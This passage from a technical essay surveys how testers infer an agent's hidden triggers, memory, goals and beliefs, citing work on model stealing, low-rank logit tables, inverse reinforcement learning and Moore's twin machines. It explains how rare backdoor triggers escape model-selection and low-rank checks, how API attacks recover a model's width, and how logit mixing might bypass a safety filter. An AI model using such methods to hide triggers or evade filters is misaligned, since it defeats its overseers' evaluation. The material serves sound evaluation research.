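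Under AIC's penalty of 2, the trigger would stay in the model. But if the simpler model is right, the odd action should occur by chance on about 500 of the 10,000 trials, and using AIC would mean adding a separate trigger for each of them. Description length is a stricter criterion than BIC if the message must also include which of the 10,000 inputs is the trigger. Identifying that input takes 13.3 bits, and knowing it saves only 4.3.

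So it is correct, as the criteria require, not to accept a trigger on this evidence, but the agent may still have one. We can find out by repeating the suspicious input. If the agent takes the odd action in all ten of ten further runs, the improvement grows by 60. A single occurrence can also be enough if the action was very unlikely under the simpler model. If that model gave it a probability of one in a million, the improvement would be 27.6.

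None of the formulas accounts for harm. Leaving out the trigger lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0003 per trial, whether the odd action is a misspelt word or a fatal dose. If the trigger never occurs in the record, the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit, and the model without it scores better on every criterion.

### Tiny networks fitted to choices

In a model built from lags, each extra parameter adds one number to the memory, but a neural network can have far more parameters than numbers in memory. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals and people. The units in these networks carry numbers from one step to the next. A network with one or two units had 40 to 80 parameters, while the psychological models they compared it with had 2 to 10. They considered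 AIC and BIC unsuitable for such a comparison, so they used cross-validation, fitting each model to some of the trials and scoring it on the others.

In one task, two monkeys chose between two options, which were rewarded with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The probabilities swapped without warning partway through each block of 80 trials. A network with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best. In a task where each choice usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, networks with two units predicted rats' choices about as well as larger ones. A network with four units predicted best for mice in a version where the links between choices and places also changed. In every dataset, the best network outperformed all the classical models, including one that made ideal use of the evidence.

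Li and colleagues estimate the dimensionality of the behaviour as the smallest number of network units that gives the best predictions. This number was 1 or 2 for most individual animals, and never more than 4. As a check, they simulated agents with a known number of internal variables, and the best network had the same number of units.

For people, networks with 5 to 20 units did best. Human cognition may be one reason, but the human tasks were also more complicated, with up to six actions or continuously varying rewards. A monkey's brain holds more than two numbers, but the estimate covers only the memory used in a particular task, and a task with two options and one kind of reward uses little.

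Flexible models also need a lot of data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they outperformed the simpler classical models. For one mouse, Li and colleagues reduced the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350 by training a large network on all the mice, then training a tiny one to imitate the large network's probabilities for that mouse. This works because the mice resemble one another, so it is probably least reliable for an individual with an unusual disposition.

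The same approach can test whether a single number is enough memory. Li and colleagues trained an artificial agent by reinforcement learning on a task with two choices. For each trial they calculated the log-odds of choosing the first option, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. They then calculated how much the log-odds changed after the outcome. If the log-odds were the agent's entire state, trials that began with the same log-odds and had the same outcome would show the same change. The changes varied slightly, so the agent was retaining something else about its history. Apart from this, it behaved like a Bayesian learner with one variable, although earlier work had interpreted such agents as planning with a model of the task.

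### Counting states with a Hankel matrix

If an agent is linear, a tester can count its states without fitting a series of models. Take the agent with two memories again, one that halves at each step and one that loses a tenth. After a single input of 1, its outputs are 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854, 0.7186 and so on. Call them h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, and arrange them in a table where each row starts one step later than the row above:

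[ 2      1.4     1.06   ]
[ 1.4    1.06    0.854  ]
[ 1.06   0.854   0.7186 ]

This is a Hankel matrix. Its rows correspond to past inputs and its columns to future outputs. If we number both from zero, the entry in row i and column j is the output j steps from now caused by an input of 1 made i steps ago.

The third row is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. Every later row is the same combination of the two rows before it, so the rank stays at 2 however far we extend the table. The rank stops growing because past inputs can affect future outputs only through the present state. A unit input i steps ago contributes AⁱB to the state, and a state x contributes CAʲx to the output j steps later. The table is therefore the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, where n is the number of states, and such a product has rank at most n.

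In the 1960s, B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman showed that the rank equals the number of states in the smallest linear model with these responses, so superfluous states don't add to it. They also showed how to construct A, B and C from the table, up to the choice of T. In our example, the two rates are the solutions of z² = 1.4z − 0.45, which are 0.5 and 0.9.

A table of noisy measurements nearly always has the highest rank its size allows, so its rank can't be used to count the states. Engineers look instead at the table's singular values, which measure how large it is along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. With noisy data, the number of large singular values before a sharp drop suggests how many states are real.

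A real state can fall below that drop. Suppose the second memory affects the output only a thousandth as much as the first, so that

h(k) = 0.5ᵏ + 0.001 × 0.9ᵏ

The rank is still 2. But the first 2-by-2 block of the table is

[ 1.001    0.5009  ]
[ 0.5009   0.25081 ]

and its singular values are about 1.25 and 0.00013. If the measurements have a typical error of 0.001, the noise alone will produce a second singular value of about 0.001. The tester would have to repeat the experiment about 8,000 times and average the results to bring the noise down to a tenth of the true value.

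A state with a small singular value can still have a large effect later. If the second memory grew by a fifth at each step instead of shrinking, the second singular value of this block would be about 0.0004, and the same noise would hide it. But fifty steps later, that memory would add 9.1 to the output.

### The width of production models

Testers can also use rank to measure part of a language model. The model's last step computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logits come from multiplying a matrix W by a list of d numbers from the previous layer, where d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. If we write the logits for many different prompts as the rows of a table, the table's rank is at most d, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

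Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the width of models whose makers had kept it secret. They first tried the method on six open models. With Pythia-1.4B, the number of substantial singular values rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped rising. The method's result was within 1 of the true width for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it gave 757. They showed that this model's outputs use only 757 dimensions, so the method had found the smallest equivalent layer.

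OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than logits, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which put all four in the top five along with the token that was most likely without the bias, and calculated the differences between their logits. With OpenAI's permission, they measured widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For ada and babbage, they also recovered W, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix.

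OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent this or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept biases. Ellis and colleagues therefore used prompts made of meaningless strings of mixed scripts and symbols, after which almost any token may come next. They sampled until the same large set of tokens had appeared after every prompt, then estimated the model's width from the table of log-probabilities. On 32 open models, their estimates were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. Models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that if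 an interface accepts biases, rounding errors can reveal information about the logits even when it returns only tokens.

Providers can also deliberately distort the measurement. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions of random noise too weak to noticeably affect its predictions.

The model's width limits how many independent numbers can influence the next token, which is different from how much memory the model has. A transformer can use the earlier text again at every step, so two histories might lead to the same next token but different tokens later. To measure memory, the columns of the table must cover longer futures, as in a Hankel matrix.

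### A table of histories and futures

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built such a table. Each row is a history, which is a piece of text given to the model. Each column pairs a future, which is a further piece of text, with one candidate for the token after it. The entry is that token's logit after the history and then the future, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. If two histories have identical rows, the model treats them the same way for every future in the table.

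The tables had up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 candidate tokens for each future. The main experiments used text from Wikipedia, and others used scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. The models were OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters each, and Mamba-1.4B, which keeps a fixed-size state instead of accessing the earlier text directly.

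The singular values fell without a sharp drop, with the ith roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most of the tables and about 0.536 for OLMo-7B. An α of 1/2 is a threshold because the error of the best rank-r approximation depends on the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the rth. If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite even for an infinite table, so for any given accuracy, some fixed rank is enough for tables of every size. If α is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained copy of OLMo-1B had an α of about 0.374, so the low-rank structure must come from training.

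A value of 0.536 only just passes the threshold. For an infinite table with that α, the error falls as 1/r^0.036, so halving the error would require a rank about 200 million times larger. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted α tends to decrease slightly as the tables grow. But when they measured how far the approximation's next-token probabilities were from the model's, the error fell steadily up to rank 500, at about the same rate in small and large tables.

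They then used the table to generate text. Suppose the row for a target prompt is approximately 0.7 times the row for one history plus 0.3 times the row for another. To continue the target prompt, we can get the model's logits after each history and mix them in the same proportions. If the only tokens are "yes" and "no", and the logit of "yes" is 2 after the first history and −1 after the second, the mixed logit is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The logit of "no" is then −1.1, so "yes" has a probability of 90 per cent. We sample a token, append it to both histories, and repeat with the same proportions. We can use the fundamental lemma to predict a linear system's outputs in much the same way, by combining windows from an old record.

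The real experiment combined up to 40,000 histories, and the method still worked when Golowich and colleagues turned the histories into nonsense by shuffling all the tokens among them. The continuations were often unnatural but generally reflected the target prompt. For example, a continuation of a sentence about a radio station in Oklahoma mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. On average, the method's next-token probabilities were closer to the model's own than were those from an earlier training checkpoint, or from the same model given only the last five tokens.

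Golowich and colleagues point out that someone might use this to get an answer to a prompt that a safety filter would block. In their experiments, however, calculating the proportions required queries that contained the target prompt. They expect that a different, weaker model could supply the proportions instead, but they didn't test this.

### What the learning theorem assumes

If the table had rank exactly r for all histories and futures, the language model would be equivalent to a much simpler machine whose state is a list of r numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix A that depends on the token and its position, and the logits are a linear function of the state. This is the linear state model again, except that A is not fixed.

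A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), gives an algorithm that efficiently learns a model of this kind, even if its rank is only approximately low. The tester must be able to request the logits after any text. Samples of the model's writing are not enough, because even a rank-2 model can contain a pattern that no known efficient method can learn from samples. A simplified version of the algorithm produced a rank-4,000 copy of a small story-writing model, and the copy generated readable sentences.

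The theorem requires the average error of the rank-r approximation to be below 1/r^C, where C is a large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured an error for OLMo2-1B that fell only as 1/r^0.1. Going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces that error by 37 per cent. Even if C were just 1, the required error would fall by 99 per cent over the same range, so raising the rank makes the condition harder to meet. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the theorem as a starting point. It doesn't yet guarantee that anyone can learn a real language model this way.

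The theorem's condition also concerns only the average error, over histories and futures that the model would typically write. Suppose a phrase appears in one history in a million, and the approximation's logits are wrong by 10 whenever it does. That can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 22,000, but it adds only 0.00001 to the average error. The learning algorithm would also be unlikely to find the phrase. Every text it submits consists of two stretches sampled from the model, each followed by one arbitrary token, so a phrase made of several unusual words would almost never appear.

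Even if the tester's table includes a trigger, a low-rank approximation can remove it. For example, a table might contain 10,000 ordinary histories that all have the same row of 100 entries, each 1 or −1. It also contains one history with the trigger, whose row is made up of 1s and −1s but agrees with the ordinary row in exactly half the places. The singular values are 1,000 and 10. The best rank-1 approximation leaves out only about 0.01 per cent of the table's sum of squares, but it replaces the trigger's row with zeros. Checking the largest error in any single row would reveal the problem, but only for histories in the table.

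## From a policy to beliefs and goals

A tester who knew an agent's complete policy, including its response to every trigger, could predict the agent's actions but might still not know what it wants or believes. This matters because some agents, like McRuer's pilots, adapt to each new environment while keeping the same aim. The goal of such an agent is a better guide to its behaviour in a new environment than its habits in the old one. Most research on inferring goals therefore treats a policy as a rule for acting in a single environment that the agent understands.

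### Costs that fit the same behaviour

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable, a linear control law, measurable states and quadratic costs. The agent in this problem is perfectly rational, since it minimizes its cost exactly.

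Take a dosing agent whose drug lowers the next reading by 1 per unit. Its present reading is x, so a dose of a leads to a next reading of x − a. It chooses the dose that minimizes

(x − a)² + s(x − a) + a² + ca

The squared terms penalize readings far from the target and large doses. The number s is an extra cost for each unit of the next reading, and c is an extra cost for each unit of the drug. Setting the derivative to zero gives

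a = 0.5x + (s − c)/4

An agent with s = 4 and c = 0 has an extra dislike of high readings. An agent with s = 0 and c = −4 has no such dislike, but it gains 4 from every unit of the drug it gives. Both follow the rule a = 0.5x + 1, so we can't tell from their doses which of them likes giving the drug.

The two agents give different doses if someone replaces the drug with one that is half as strong. The next reading is then x − 0.5a, and the best dose is 0.4x + 0.2s − 0.4c. At a reading of 10, the first agent gives 4.8 and the second gives 5.6. An agent's doses of the original drug determine only s − c, but its doses of both drugs determine s and c separately.

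An agent's planning horizon can also be ambiguous. A dose of 0.5x is optimal for an agent that looks one step ahead and puts equal weight on the squares of the reading and the dose. It is also optimal for an agent that minimizes the total over all future steps and gives the squared reading half as much weight as the squared dose. But no cost function of this kind makes a dose above x optimal, so an agent that gives 1.2x and overshoots the target every time must have a different kind of cost function or be making mistakes.

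*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first action and then plan again. Such an agent always uses the same linear rule, so a record of its behaviour, however long, can't determine more unknowns than the rule has numbers. For example, a quadratic cost on four state variables can have ten separate weights, but a linear rule for a single dose has only four numbers, or five with a constant.

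Predicting the agent's actions is easier than recovering its cost function. Jin and colleagues prove that all cost functions that reproduce the observed actions also predict the same action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states. The affine hull is the set of all weighted sums of those states in which the weights, which may be negative, add up to 1. With a single state variable, the doses at two different readings are enough to predict the dose at any other reading, because two points determine a line. The guarantee holds only while the environment and the planning horizon stay the same, as the weaker drug illustrates.

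An agent with a deadline can reveal more, because its rule changes as the deadline approaches. In *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, Zhang and Ringh (2022) prove that the costs on the states are then identifiable. They assume that the agent is optimal, that the tester knows the system's dynamics and the cost of control, and that the longest runs have more steps than the system has states. The runs' starting states must also span every direction, which is Zhang and Ringh's version of persistent excitation. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) treats the harder case of unknown dynamics, and gives a condition under which noiseless records of optimal behaviour determine both the dynamics and the costs.

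### Consistent estimates from noisy records

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) proves that its estimator is consistent for a broad class of nonlinear systems with noisy observations. The proof assumes that the expert is exactly optimal, that its cost is a weighted sum of known terms, and that the tester knows the dynamics and the distribution of the noise.

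Their excitation condition requires the recorded part of a run to cover every state that the expert has a non-negligible chance of reaching later. This is much weaker than requiring variety in every direction. If the expert always avoids some region, the guarantee still holds even if the record omits that region.

However, the guarantee is only that the expert's behaviour is optimal for the estimated cost, and this may be true of several costs. The earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, gives the example of an agent that always chooses a = 0, which minimizes both a² and a⁴. Their estimates approach the true cost if only one cost fits, but they leave the question of when that happens to future research. An estimated cost can still be useful. In their simulations of an inverted pendulum, controllers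 based on the estimated cost handled changed conditions and model errors better than controllers that copied the expert's actions.

Testers can also influence the data by offering incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses a loop in which past behaviour determines the estimates of agents' preferences, the estimates determine the next incentives, and those incentives shape later behaviour. The estimates are still consistent if enough information accumulates about every unknown parameter.

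### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same question for agents that seek rewards. The agent moves between states by taking actions and maximizes its total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same policy. For instance, a reward of zero in every state explains any policy, because every policy is then optimal.

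*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity. One, representational ambiguity, remains whatever the tester does. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. The all-zero reward also remains possible after any number of experiments, because an agent with no preferences might happen to behave like one that has them.

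Experimental ambiguity arises because the tester has not tried enough environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little. If the tester moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y, y must have some reward.

Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can design any environment on d states can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a number of environments of order log(d/ε), where ε is the allowed error when rewards run from 0 to 1. The method has two stages:

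- To find the best state, the tester pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. The tester finds the worst state in the same way.
- In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7. The tester finds this point by repeatedly halving the range of α, for all states at once.

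With 1,024 states and an allowed error of 0.01, this takes 10 environments for the best state, 10 for the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 27 altogether.

The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, understands each one and keeps the same rewards throughout. The tester must also see the agent's choice in every state. A single mistake by the agent can cause a large error. For example, if a state's reward is 0.7 but the agent wrongly takes the first gamble, at α = 0.5, the search continues below 0.5 and gives an estimate about 0.2 too low.

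Testers can rarely design any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a tester who has to choose from a fixed set, such as mazes with different walls. They tested 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. Even the best analysis of behaviour in a single maze got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. They also prove that a tester who always picks the environment with the largest guaranteed gain in information needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

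### Two discount factors

Exact optimality is a poor description of agents that choose at random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that the agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. The probability of action a in state s is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of being in the state. The agent is more likely to choose an action with a higher Q, and a larger λ makes its choices more random. With λ = 1 and two actions whose Q values differ by 2, the agent chooses the better one 88 per cent of the time.

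Even a complete policy of this kind leaves a lot undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any values v(s) we assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

With five states and three actions, there are 15 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only ten independent numbers and does not determine the five state values.

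To see why, suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between two doors. The left door gives an immediate reward that is higher by D and leads to a room with a final reward that is higher by w. The logarithm of the odds of choosing left is D + γw. If γ = 0.5 and the agent goes left 88 per cent of the time, then D + 0.5w = 2. The agent may care only about the immediate reward (D = 2, w = 0) or only about the room (D = 0, w = 4).

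If the same agent had a discount factor of 0.9 and went left 94 per cent of the time, we would also know that D + 0.9w = 2.8. The two equations give D = 1 and w = 2. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's policies under two suitable discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine its rewards up to a constant. A tester usually can't set an agent's discount factor, but making the task end at random before the next step has the same effect as lowering it.

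The original condition for "sufficiently different" was hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent rank condition to replace it, much like the one for test inputs. Each state has one unknown value in each of the two environments, and each pair of state and action gives one equation. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. With five states and three actions, there are 15 equations in ten unknowns, and the rank must be 9. It can't be 10, because adding a constant to the rewards never changes the policy.

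These results still assume a precise kind of rationality, in which the agent's randomness follows the formula, and a tester who knows λ and both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that with the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may be false. If we thought the second discount factor in the door example was 0.7, we would get w = 4 and D = 0, and conclude that the agent didn't care about the immediate reward. Observing more agents helps. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a narrow range of discount factors could explain all the policies.

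Some preferences never affect behaviour in any of the environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather, observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the rewards. An agent that strongly prefers sunshine but can't affect the weather acts the same as it would without that preference. This makes no difference to predictions until someone gives the agent a way to influence the variable. A safety argument based on an agent's inferred goals therefore can't cover things that were outside its control during testing.

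### Why simplicity can't separate goals from biases

People and AI systems make mistakes that no simple formula describes, so a tester may have to infer an agent's biases as well as its goals. A chess player who loses may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't settle such questions from behaviour alone, even if we prefer simple explanations.

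Suppose we describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so observing the policy rules out no reward.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then give three absurd decompositions that are almost as simple as possible. For the rule a = 0.5x + 1, these are:

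- **Indifferent:** the reward is always zero, and the planner gives 0.5x + 1 whatever the reward is.
- **Greedy:** the reward is 1 for giving exactly 0.5x + 1 and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** the reward is −1 for giving exactly 0.5x + 1 and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd decomposition needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. No decomposition can be much shorter, because any planner and reward together are enough to compute the policy. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, since it must also specify which parts of the behaviour reflect goals and which are mistakes. Choosing the shortest program would therefore tend to favour the absurd decompositions.

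We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a decomposition from its opposite. Given any planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new description gives the same policy and is only a few symbols longer, but it attributes the opposite goals to the agent.

Armstrong proposes assuming more about what a preference is. For example, we might require that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so that new observations mostly affect the beliefs. For people, we can add that a red face and shouting suggest anger, or that certain choices reflect known biases. Each assumption rules out some of the absurd decompositions. But we have to supply these assumptions ourselves, because we can't infer them from behaviour. Nobody knows whether a few would be enough, or whether goals and biases are too entangled to separate even with many.

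Another reply is that goals are useful for prediction. When a football team changes ends at half-time, someone who thinks it is trying to score can predict which way it will now attack, but someone with only a list of its first-half movements can't. An AI system that has to predict people might therefore develop something like our concept of a goal without being given it.

This reply partly works against the three absurd decompositions. If the dosing agent re-plans when the drug becomes weaker, its dose at a reading of 10 falls from 6 to 4.8 or 5.6, but all three decompositions still predict 6. They can avoid this only by including the agent's policy for every environment, which a tester with limited data doesn't have. The reply fails against the reversal of signs, because a reversed planner with the opposite reward makes the same predictions in every environment. This matters to someone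 who wants to satisfy a person's preferences, which was Armstrong's aim, but not to someone who only wants predictions.

### Predicting an agent from what it believes

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour, just as different combinations of planners and goals can. Suppose an agent will pay up to 1 unit to avoid a risk. It may believe that the risk has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and would cost it 10 units, or a 1 per cent chance and would cost it 100. Its choices determine only the product of probability and cost, as with b and c in the memory cell. The results on rewards avoid this problem by assuming that the agent understands its environment. To study beliefs, we can instead assume that we know what the agent is trying to maximize.

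*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats beliefs as a way of describing behaviour, as when we say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The agent in the paper has a causal model of the world, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on unobserved factors, and it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The tester sees the agent's decisions, the information it had and the resulting utility, which runs from 0 to 1.

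The agent is also assumed to be grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the tester observed it. The tester wants to predict what the agent will do after a shift that forces some variable to a particular value. The agent is weakly predictable if the tester can rule out at least one decision under every causal model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if the tester can rule out all but one.

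Let z be the value that the shift imposes, and c the information the agent has when it decides. For each decision d, the tester calculates three numbers from the old data:

- p, the probability that c and z occurred together
- m, the average utility in those cases
- q, the probability that the variable did not have the value z

The lowest and highest expected utility that the agent could assign to d after the shift are

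L(d) = mp / (p + q)
U(d) = (mp + q) / (p + q)

The term mp is the contribution of cases where the variable already had the value z. The shift doesn't change these cases, so they are the same in all the models. The term q covers the other cases, where the data don't show what would happen if the variable were forced to z. These cases all have utility 0 in the lower limit and utility 1 in the upper limit. The denominator includes q because these cases might all look like c after the shift.

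The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues is that the tester can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d is better at its worst than d* is at its best, that is, L(d) > U(d*). If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for every decision there is another that is better under one model that fits all the data and worse under a different model that also fits.

### The medical example

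Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, written as Z, which is either 0 or 1. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the system nor the tester can tell apart. Here are the outcomes under two causal models, with 1 for a good outcome and the result of treatment 0 given first:

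| Patient type | Z without the second drug | Outcomes without it, both models | Outcomes with it, model A | Outcomes with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without the second drug, the two models agree about every patient, so we cannot tell from any record of the system's work which one it has learned. With the second drug, treatments 1 and 0 succeed for 80 and 20 per cent of patients respectively in model A. In model B, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. The system would choose treatment 1 if it had learned model A and treatment 0 if it had learned model B.

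We can calculate the limits from the original data. The system has no other information about the patients, so we can ignore c. Blood pressure was already 1 for 40 per cent of the patients, so p = 0.4 and q = 0.6. Among that 40 per cent, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The expected utility of treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8.

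In the worst case for treatment 1, its advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and in the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. The data narrow the possibilities a little, since both numbers could have been as low as −1.

The prediction becomes possible if the shift imposes a condition that was already common. Suppose Z was 1 for 90 per cent of patients, and that among them treatment 1 worked 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 worked 40 per cent. Treatment 1 would then have an expected utility of at least 0.72, and treatment 0 at most 0.46, so the system would choose treatment 1. But if Z was 1 for half or fewer of the patients given each treatment, no results could rule out either treatment.

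Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an agent believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. Such beliefs concern what would have happened if the agent or its circumstances had been different, and models that match on everything observed can have different implications for those hypothetical cases.

### Recovering an agent's model of its environment

A 2025 result by Jonathan Richens and colleagues seems to point the other way. They prove that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, and a tester can extract this model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

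Suppose an action has an unknown probability P of leading to a certain state. The tester asks the agent to try the action 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, reaching the state at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. If P is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70, because its chances of achieving these goals are about 55 and 54 per cent. The tester can infer from this switch that P is about 0.7.

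The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to n steps. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.065. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, it rises to 0.092. Goals with a hundred times as many steps would cut either limit to a tenth.

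The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To reach a state on the next move, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely it is. An agent that prefers one action to another could give the first a 0.7 chance of success and the second 0.6, or give them 0.2 and 0.1. It would make the same choices in both cases, so no tester can recover the probabilities from them.

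The two results are compatible because they concern different knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover what an agent's policy implies about the effects of its own actions. In the medical example, grounding already gives the tester this knowledge, but the prediction still fails because neither treatment fixes the patient's blood pressure the way the second drug does. A tester needs to see how the agent behaves under such changes to recover its beliefs about them. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

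An evaluator of a language model can test some of these changes directly by telling the model about the second drug and asking it to choose a treatment. If the model is trying to help the patient, its choice would show which treatment it expects to work better.

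## Agents with finite memory

Many of the results on memory so far concern linear agents. An agent that reads and writes symbols is closer to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states. The machine's current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. Such a machine can follow any rule that needs only finite memory. A machine with n states has log₂ n bits of memory, so a machine with 8 states has 3 bits.

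In 1956 Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* ("gedanken-experiment" means "thought experiment"). The paper is about what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it.

### A twin that changes later

Theorem 2 of Moore's paper is that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment but behaves differently in another. We can prove it by building the other machine:

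1. Take a machine with n states and an experiment of k steps.
2. Give its twin the same n states and a counter that runs from 0 to k. Each state of the twin is a pair, made up of one of the original states and a counter value, so it has n(k + 1) states.
3. At each input, the twin changes its original state as the first machine would, and adds 1 to the counter until it reaches k.
4. While the counter is below k, the twin gives the first machine's output. Once the counter is at k, it gives a different one.

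The counter is 0 at the first input and k − 1 at the last, so the twin's outputs match the original's throughout the experiment. At the next input the counter is k, and the outputs differ.

Take an agent that deletes a file on request only if it has permission, where each permission covers one deletion. It needs two states, one for having permission and one for not having it. For an experiment of a million steps, its twin has 2,000,002 states. That sounds like a lot, but the extra memory is only

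log₂(n(k + 1)) − log₂ n = log₂(k + 1)

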